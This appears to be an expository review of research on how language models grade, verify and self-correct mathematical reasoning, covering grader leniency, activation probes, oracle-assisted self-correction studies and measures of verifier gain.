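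The paper illustrates the bias with a problem about Jeff, who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. How many trucks does he have? The circular solution gives the right answer, 20, and justifies it with invented rules such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. It wrote that the student's explanation was equivalent to

*t* + 2*t* = 60, so 3*t* = 60 and *t* = 20,

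then checked that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. It called the invented principles unnecessary but harmless. The annotator labelled this as explaining the flaw away, on the grounds that the student never wrote the equation.

That label seems too harsh. The solution describes 20 as "the value which, when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60". This clumsy phrase is arguably the equation in words, and anyone can check that 20 satisfies it. But the solution doesn't explain how to get from the condition to the number. GPT 6 Astra supplied that explanation itself and gave the student credit for it. Full marks were too generous under a rubric that penalises logical leaps, but the model didn't invent the relationship between cars and trucks.

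Model graders also repair flawed proofs instead of rejecting them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, includes a grading prompt meant to prevent this. The prompt instructs the model to act as a verifier, "NOT a solver", and not to fill any gaps it finds.

### What the activations contain

Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the verdict, so Sun and colleagues also looked inside four open models: GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 235 billion parameters. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from those numbers. It computes

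*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers choose *w* and *b* using labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Here the probe classified reasoning as valid or invalid from activations at the end of the solution, just before the model began its evaluation. The researchers trained the probe on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed solutions that it had rejected. On new examples of these two types, the GPT-oss-20B probe was right about 89% of the time, but on flawed solutions that the model had accepted, it was right less than half the time. The paper concludes that a valid answer can corrupt the model's representation of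 invalid reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, because in its training examples the model had accepted all the valid reasoning and rejected all the invalid reasoning. Such a probe would be wrong about exactly the flawed solutions that the model accepted. The researchers therefore trained a second probe with those solutions included, but on GPT-oss-20B it still did little better than chance on them.

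The paper's breakdown by type of flaw is difficult to square with that result. It compares how often each model's verdict caught a flaw with how often a probe trained on all the groups did:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict / probe | Qwen3-4B: verdict / probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% / 97% | 88% / 96% | 100% / 98% |
| Missing premises | 68% / 66% | 63% / 68% | 73% / 78% |
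| Shuffled reasoning | 23% / 84% | 17% / 84% | 50% / 93% |
| Missing reasoning | 41% / 57% | 14% / 66% | 38% / 70% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77% of the shuffled solutions, but the probe identified 84% of them as flawed. If both figures cover the same solutions, the probe flagged at least 79% of the ones the model wrongly accepted, so the model's verdicts on these solutions often didn't reflect the information available.

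Sun and colleagues take this as further evidence of confirmation bias, but it fits a more lenient explanation equally well. A probe can detect that steps are out of order even if the model doesn't treat disorder as a mistake. For example, GPT-5.4 called the order of one shuffled solution "not ideal" but found no real logical flaw in it, and every calculation in that solution was correct.

The researchers also applied probes at ten points during the written evaluation. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B later accepted, the probes' estimated probability that the reasoning was valid began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The activations did not clearly favour either verdict at the start, and the model moved towards acceptance as it wrote.

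### Changing the final answer

To test whether the answer causes the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer, leaving the working unchanged. They recorded the activations that this wrong answer produced. Then they ran the model on the original solution and replaced the right answer's activations with the recorded ones (causal patching). They patched every layer at once and, separately, only the layer where the probe worked best. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text without patching. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from "correct" to "incorrect".

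| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced at all layers | Activations replaced at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The right answer clearly affected these verdicts. Replacing the activations at every layer is nearly the same as changing the text, so the single-layer result is more informative. It shows that much of the effect passes through a layer whose activations also carry information about whether the reasoning is valid.

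Changing the answer to a wrong one gives the model a new reason to reject the solution, so the flips don't show that the right answer had stopped it from noticing the flaw. A grader that checks answers but never penalises empty reasoning would flip in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem that ends in an expression beginning 21*a*⁵. After the researchers changed this to 22*a*⁵, the model rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong and did not object to the empty reasoning. The paper still labels this response a strict rejection, a category meant for graders that spot the flaw.

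A better test would count how often graders mention the original flaw when the answer is right and when it is wrong. If they mention it more often when the answer is wrong, a right answer makes them less likely to look for flaws or to object.

Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions after their final answers had become wrong. Comparing answers can't explain those verdicts, since the answers would not have matched. This model seems to have been lenient about both the reasoning and the answer. In the paper's first version, answer validity "is responsible" for the bias. In the current version, it is "a causal factor" that acts jointly with the type of flaw, which fits the evidence better.

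### When a missing step is a mistake

People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so it may have been reasonable for the models to accept some of them. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that he has 40 miles left after the first stop and concludes, without showing 40 − 15, that he rode 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction without writing it down, and many teachers would probably agree.

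Professional mathematicians also disagree about what makes an argument acceptable. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid and found substantial disagreement. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians' judgments of identical arguments depended on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them. Such disagreement has limits. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments, and the disputes centred on a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which the participants considered unusual.

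Sun and colleagues reply that the graders had clear instructions. This is convincing for shuffled steps, because one of the six marked examples is a shuffled solution with a mark of 1. Another example covers missing premises. But none of the six shows a missing step or a circular argument, and the rubric covers these only through general phrases such as "logical leaps". A stricter prompt instructed the open models to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. They still caught only 14 to 41% of the missing steps in the breakdown above. However, the prompt didn't make clear whether leaving out one easy subtraction counts as a gap.

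The marks count against the most charitable reading. A grader that considers an omission real but minor can give a 2. Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 20% of the VAIR solutions, but the other models seldom did. They mostly gave either full marks or a 0 or 1.

To estimate how much this dispute matters, suppose that every acceptance of a solution with a missing step was fair. GPT 5 accepted about 484 flawed solutions, and at most 228 of them had a missing step, so it must have accepted at least 256 of the other 773, or about a third. The same calculation for o1 gives about two thirds. Fable 5 accepted only about 166 flawed solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 211, so missing steps could account for all of their errors. The failure is therefore well established for the weaker graders, but the results for the best two depend on how strict a grader should be.

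Missing premises raise a different problem for the explanation that graders solve the question independently and confirm the answer. If a question omits a necessary fact, a grader that tries to solve it should find that it can't. To accept the solution, the grader has to take the missing fact from the solution or perhaps remember the original question from training, which is a serious failure of checking.

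Process reward models failed in a similar way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, 68% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with missing steps. It scores steps without writing out its own solution, so explicitly solving the problem first can't be the cause of its failures.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be part of the cause. A common way to label a step is to have a model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model may correct a bad step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step gets a good label. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a model trained on 860,000 examples labelled this way scored 40 out of 100 at finding errors, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5.

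Model graders can also be lenient towards incomplete reasoning in solutions that have not been artificially damaged. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model graders with human graders on real students' work, and every model badly misjudged at least 26% of the solutions. In the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro disagreed most with the human graders, it tended to accept roughly correct work, while they demanded more rigour. This suggests that what looks like answer confirmation is at least partly a looser standard for what counts as a complete solution.

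### A test that left the answer in view

A visible final answer can also make a model seem worse at judging reasoning than it is. This happened in *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, a 2026 study of base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could recognise good reasoning on problems it couldn't solve. If so, it might be able to improve by learning from its own judgments.

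The researchers pre-registered their main test, fixing the design and the criteria for success before running it. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The model had solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. The test failed on every criterion, and the researchers cancelled a planned run on a larger model.

They then took a different approach, showing models of up to 72 billion parameters either a correct solution or a corrupted one and measuring the probability each model gave to a fixed final answer. A model that was following the reasoning should have given that answer a lower probability after the corrupted version. Across 17 measurements they found almost no difference, and they concluded that models in general had reached a limit in how well they could tell good reasoning from bad.

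According to a companion paper, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a reviewer then noticed that the corrupted solutions still showed the original final answer. A model could give that answer a high probability by copying it, whether or not it had followed the steps, so the measurements could not have detected sensitivity to the reasoning. This mistake invalidated the 17 later measurements and the conclusion drawn from them. The pre-registered test was separate, and its negative result still stands.

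Researchers often corrupt part of a worked solution, ask a model for the answer, and treat the drop in accuracy as a sign of how much that part matters. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that this drop can come mainly from corrupting the stated final answer. Corrupting the last third of solutions to GSM8K problems lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points once the sentence stating the final answer had been removed.

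Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. This weakness therefore shrinks quickly as models get larger. The VAIR results show that larger models can still accept flawed reasoning, but the stated answer in that test is correct, so a model that compares it with its own answer would not detect the flaw that way.

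After the reviewer's correction, the AIME researchers ran four new tests on eleven open models. One changed the final answer along with the reasoning, and another asked directly for a yes-or-no verdict. A third measured how unexpected each token was to the model and found a signal at the point of corruption on every problem. The researchers call this perception and say every model has it. "Perception" may be too strong a word, because an altered number can be unexpected without the model treating it as a mathematical error.

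Explicit verdicts varied more. The Qwen models and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could distinguish correct from corrupted solutions, while the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 barely could. Five minutes of training on 1,000 yes-or-no examples was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B pass. Such a quick improvement suggests that the model already had some relevant information and mainly needed to learn how to turn it into a verdict. In the VAIR study, probes of the open models also did much better than the models' verdicts on shuffled solutions.

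### Checking steps on harder problems

When models solve nearly every problem, as they do in VAIR, their judging score can't be much higher than their solving score. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, which left more room for a higher judging score. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

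A model could not have achieved this result by accepting every step. If 70 of its 100 steps were correct and it accepted all 100, it would score 70% on both measures. To score higher at judging, it has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. If it rejected 15 of the 30 wrong steps and 5 of the 70 right ones, its judging score would be 80%. It would still have accepted half of its errors, and one undetected error can ruin a solution.

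Locating an error in a solution is harder than detecting that there is one. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) compared mathematics tutors based on GPT-4 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 tutor was better at both solving problems and judging steps, but the tutors sometimes identified the right error and assigned it to a neighbouring step. Although a student would still learn something from that feedback, a program that corrects a solution by rewriting only the step named in the verdict would change the wrong line.

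## Revising an answer with and without an oracle

A model that finds a mistake in its own solution could correct it. Researchers test this with a loop in which the model answers a question, criticises its answer, revises it, and then stops or repeats the process. They call this intrinsic self-correction when the model has only the question and its own text to work with. Early studies reported large gains from such loops, but several used an oracle in the process.

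### Using the answer key to decide when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the loop on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first followed earlier studies, comparing each answer with the answer key and stopping as soon as it was right. Then they removed the key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

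| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping by answer key | Revised without the key, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 attempted 200 of the GSM8K problems and got 191 right at first. With the answer key, it revised only the nine wrong answers and corrected four of them. Without the key, it had 178 right answers after two rounds of revision, 13 fewer than it started with.

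An equation in Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes clear why the 97.5% cannot measure self-correction. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that revision spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *r* − *a* · *h*.

Stopping at every right answer makes *h* zero. Accuracy then can't fall, however badly the model judges its own work.

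Blind guessing would also look like self-correction under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a guesser who is told an answer is wrong and gets two more tries will find the right option half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by criticising its answers. It would raise GPT-4's to 91%, well above the 85.5% it actually reached.

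When GPT-3.5 revised its CommonSenseQA answers without the answer key, it lost about half its accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there look plausible, and that asking a model to look for problems pushes it to pick another one. None of their prompts improved accuracy, but the size of the loss depended on the wording. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to report any serious problems with its GSM8K answers, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 91.0%, or one problem in 200.

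A poor first prompt can also make self-correction seem more useful than it is. One earlier study had models write text containing a list of required words, and reported that self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. Its critique prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller explanation into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

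*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found both problems across the literature up to May 2024. It concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves on general tasks through prompting alone under fair conditions. The exception was tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately.

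### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided multiple-choice questions, where ruling out a few options gives the answer away. They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four domains in which a program can check any proposed solution:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network, using a fixed number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
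- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of planning problem after the researchers have replaced the usual words with misleading ones, such as an action called "succumb".

In each round, GPT-4 was given all its earlier guesses and the criticism of them, then guessed again, until the critic accepted a guess or 15 rounds had passed. The critic was either GPT-4 itself or a sound verifier. In different variations, the sound verifier reported only that the guess was wrong, the first error, or every error. In a final variation, the researchers dropped the criticism and the history and repeated the original question until the sound verifier accepted an answer or GPT-4 had used up its guesses.

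| Share of problems solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no critic | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 as critic | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sound verifier, up to 15 repeated guesses | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
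| Sound verifier, up to 25 repeated guesses | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Unlike an answer key, a sound verifier is available to anyone with such a problem to solve. But the gain comes from combining GPT-4 with the verifier, so it is not evidence that GPT-4 can judge its own work.

GPT-4 did worse in three domains when it critiqued its own answers, although the falls from 5% to 3% and from 4% to 0% amount to only a few problems. The fall in graph colouring was much larger, and GPT-4's error rates as a verifier explain it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

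| Domain | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 84% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 49% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 83% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 51% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so when it found a correct one, it usually discarded it and kept guessing until the rounds ran out. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, its verdicts were about as useful as rejecting every answer. Its criticisms of colourings often mentioned links that didn't exist and missed the ones that broke the rule.

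Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where accuracy rose from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 was about equally good at judging in Game of 24, but it started from a much lower accuracy there. Out of 1,000 first guesses at Game of 24, about 50 would be right, and GPT-4 would accept about 40 of those along with 99 wrong ones. Out of 1,000 Blocksworld plans, it would accept 338 right ones and 111 wrong ones. (These estimates use the published error rates. The Blocksworld counts behind them don't quite add up, since they imply an overall accuracy of 82% and the paper gives 72%.)

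Even so, the error rates suggest that accuracy on Game of 24 should have improved a little, because GPT-4 was far more likely to accept a right expression than a wrong one. Stechly and colleagues point to a second source of error in misleading criticism, which can steer later guesses away from the right answer. They also found that GPT-4's verdicts did not always follow from its own arithmetic. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of the expressions that did equal 24 but marked only 79.1% of them as correct.

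### How much the criticism contributed

With a sound verifier, repeating the question without criticism kept most of the gain. In graph colouring, 15 repeated guesses solved 40% of the problems, slightly more than any version with criticism. With 25 guesses, repetition also did best in Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld. Repetition also keeps token use low, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is mainly useful for producing ideas, and that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one.

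They also write that the level of detail in the criticism made very little difference, which is true in three domains but not in Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 60% of Blocksworld problems when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error. With 25 repeated guesses, GPT-4 solved 72%. Knowing which move was impossible evidently helped it repair a plan.

Some models may make better use of feedback than others. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving their programs over successive rounds, while non-reasoning models soon stopped improving.

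### Whether a problem's complexity matters to a language model

Stechly and colleagues doubt that the argument from P and NP applies to language models. They think these models do something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what usually follows similar requests. If so, a problem's complexity would make no difference.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) state this view most fully in *Position*. They argue that a model takes the same time to produce its next token however hard the question is, so it can't be reasoning in a principled way. They add that unless a model has trained on corrections as well as correct solutions, its criticism need not be relevant, let alone right. Their main evidence is that GPT-4 does much worse when the names in a problem change. Given one worked example, it solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems but only 4% of the Mystery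 versions, which differ only in the names they use. An ordinary planning program would do equally well on both. When GPT-4 judged plans, its false rejection rate rose from 15.5% in Blocksworld to 97.1% in the Mystery version, although the procedure for checking a plan is identical.

One reply is that a model can write out its check. Each extra token adds computation, so a long check gets more computation than a one-word verdict. Kambhampati and colleagues object that asking for step-by-step reasoning changes the original request. That is true, but the objection also implies that the model can do better with a different request.

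Kamoi and colleagues expect self-correction to work where checking is much easier than solving, which would mean that complexity does matter. One of their examples is Game of 24, where you can check an answer by doing the arithmetic and seeing whether the result is 24. But GPT-4's own criticism didn't help it in that game.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, give a stronger reply. They returned to Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and prompted it to check each move in a plan by looking up the move's required conditions, deciding whether they held, and writing down the resulting positions of the blocks. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model criticised each plan five times and took the majority verdict, accuracy reached 89.3%, compared with 91.5% when a sound verifier replaced the model's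 verdicts.

Most of the gain came from the instructions. On a set with three to seven blocks, self-critique with full instructions reached 79.5% accuracy. A prompt that asked for reasoning about the plan, but not for a check of each move, raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Self-critique also raised accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the sound verifier.

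An oracle played a small part in the highest Blocksworld scores. The critique prompt contained eight worked examples, whose verdicts Bohnet and colleagues had verified with a checking program. This can't explain the whole effect, because a prompt without examples raised accuracy on a delivery-planning task from 60.7% to 93.2%.

Supporters of the retrieval view could answer that the researchers supplied the checking procedure and the model only followed it. But if a model can reliably follow a short procedure, then it matters how long the procedure is and whether a problem has a short check. The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that one early model was poor at checking solutions under particular prompts, not that language models in general can't check their own.

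### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. The mistakes were usually obvious, such as a word disappearing from the list halfway through the sorting.

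GPT-4 was the best at finding the mistakes, but it identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 53% of the time. PaLM 2 did so at most 25% of the time. The annotators, who had no special expertise, agreed with one another almost perfectly.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, the researchers told it where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce something different, and then continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting a random step corrected between 5% and 22%, so knowing the location helped.

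The paper's title somewhat overstates how well models can fix mistakes. Finding errors was an important obstacle, but PaLM 2 failed to correct most of its wrong answers even when an oracle showed it where the mistake was. Of the answers that had been right despite a mistake in the working, up to 11% became wrong when the model rewrote the faulty step.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that noticing errors and correcting them are only weakly related. On a set of GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but corrected 29%, presumably because it often solved the problem again and reached a different answer without first judging the old one wrong.

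Li used the answer key to select wrong solutions and tested the models only on those, so GPT-3.5's 82% might reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong more than an ability to detect errors. The correction rates also leave out any right answers that the models would have changed to wrong ones.

Li also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. DeepSeek's chat model, the most accurate of the three, corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (17%), but this sample is too small to establish a difference from the other two. With self-generated hints about the location of the error, DeepSeek corrected 8 of the 30, although Li writes that these hints hurt every model.

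### Errors in one's own text and in other people's

Perhaps a model can recognise an error but doesn't react to it in its own writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the statement appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The measure is

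blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in a user's text but only 20% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in its correction rate. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to faulty steps in competition mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after an error in the model's text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct their errors but did not start doing so on their own.

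Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to their training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contains 30 such words in one large reasoning dataset and 170 in another. Training the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

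The two versions differ in more than who wrote the error. The model gets a new turn to respond to an error in the user's message, whereas an error in its own reply may look like a finished answer, after which a model would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these explanations. In the self-correction loop, a new message prompts the model to review its earlier answer, so the blind spot may be smaller there.

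The 64.5% also comes from planted errors, which the model might never have made. Tsui therefore took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This shows that the effect also occurs with natural errors, but for most of these errors there is no evidence that the model could have recognised them.

### When unaided revision helped in 2026

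Later research has mostly shifted from whether models can correct themselves in general to when self-correction helps. Zhang tested 29 open models on yes-or-no reading questions, GSM8K problems and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. It did so most often on the reading questions, for 20 of 28 models, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on cause and effect.

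The equation given earlier accounts for some of this variation. Revision breaks even when

*a* = *r* / (*r* + *h*),

and it lowers accuracy for any model that starts above that point. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. Since only 17.4% of its answers were right at first, its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates would break even at 65%, and one that started at 80% would lose about 8 points.

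Llama's large gain may have come partly from making up for a poor first attempt, as in the word-list task that Huang and colleagues examined. An accuracy of 17.4% is far below what this model normally scores on grade-school problems, so the first prompt or the answer format may have lowered its score.

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested Self-Refine, a common version of the loop, on 170 competition problems with several newer models. GPT-5.4 mini, with extended reasoning off, improved from 22.9% to 39.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning on, fell from 88.8% to 83.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also started low, at 36.5%, but its score did not change.

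Revision helped more when the checking was better. Zou and colleagues' own method has the model test its answer against the conditions of the problem and then check its reasoning, using mathematical software for the calculations. The model still makes the judgments, so this is revision without an oracle. Average accuracy across seven model settings rose from 45.6% to 65.7%, compared with 52.2% for Self-Refine. The method corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 4% of the right ones wrong. It made no overall difference for the DeepSeek setting that started at 88.8%.

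The kind of task matters at least as much as the starting accuracy. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models the kind of true-or-false clause problem on which Kawada and Kellis's models had adopted assignments that they rejected as judges. Here, a second prompt asked each model to revisit its own answer, and all five improved:

| Model | First answer | After revision |
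|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

When revising, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a right answer to a wrong one. If it had tried each problem again without regard to its first answer, it would almost certainly have gotten some of those problems wrong. This is good evidence that the model was telling right assignments from wrong ones, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that complexity makes no difference.

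Results were very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly on the multiple-choice questions, from 11.0% to 13.5%. It changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained overall because it corrected 12% of its wrong answers, which were far more numerous. Because it had so few right answers to lose, almost any way of switching between options could have produced a small improvement.

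Stav and colleagues also had two strong models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer in each part of a varied reasoning benchmark. The average gain from revision tended to be larger on the parts rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). The ratings are models' judgements, but the pattern agrees with the results on clauses.

Prompts that push a model to change its answer can make its answers worse. Zhang tested five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while more forceful requests to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

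Zhang trained programs to decide which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. The results were mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every test used only questions new to the programs.

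## Choosing the right answer among one's own attempts

A model can attempt a problem many times and keep the attempt it judges best, instead of revising one answer. GPT-4's results with a sound verifier showed how much repeated guessing can achieve when a program reliably picks out the right guess. When the model chooses among its own attempts, its accuracy can't exceed coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, and it reaches that limit only if the model picks a correct attempt whenever there is one.

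### Measuring what a verifier adds

A verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and two verifiers each judge 100 of its answers:

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of verdicts | Share of accepted answers that are right | Gain over the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74% | 73% | 13 points |
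| Strict | 36 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 74% | 95% | 35 points |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* calls the figure in the last column verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, *F* the false acceptance rate and *R* the false rejection rate, then

precision = *a*(1 − *R*) / [*a*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *a*)*F*].

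The measure estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The strict verifier's larger gain requires more computation, because the solver needs 2.6 attempts on average to pass it, compared with 1.4 for the lenient one.

The formula assumes all problems are equally hard, so it can greatly overstate the gain. Suppose the solver is right 99% of the time on 60 problems and 1% of the time on the other 40, so that its average is still about 60%. On the hard problems it writes 99 wrong answers for every right one. The strict verifier accepts one wrong answer in twenty, so it will usually accept a wrong answer before the solver produces a right one. Retrying until the verifier accepts an answer then raises accuracy to only 64%, rather than the 95% the formula gives.

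The paper compared predicted verifier gain with the actual improvement from repeated attempts for 144 pairs of solver and verifier. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more, and the match was closer with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain therefore seems reasonable for ranking pairs, but less reliable for predicting how much any one pair will improve.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem because it works through one question at a time. Let *f*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to question *x*. A verifier *g* scores each answer, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The reweighted model is

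*f*′(*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(score of *y*),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If *J* is average accuracy over all questions, the generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*).

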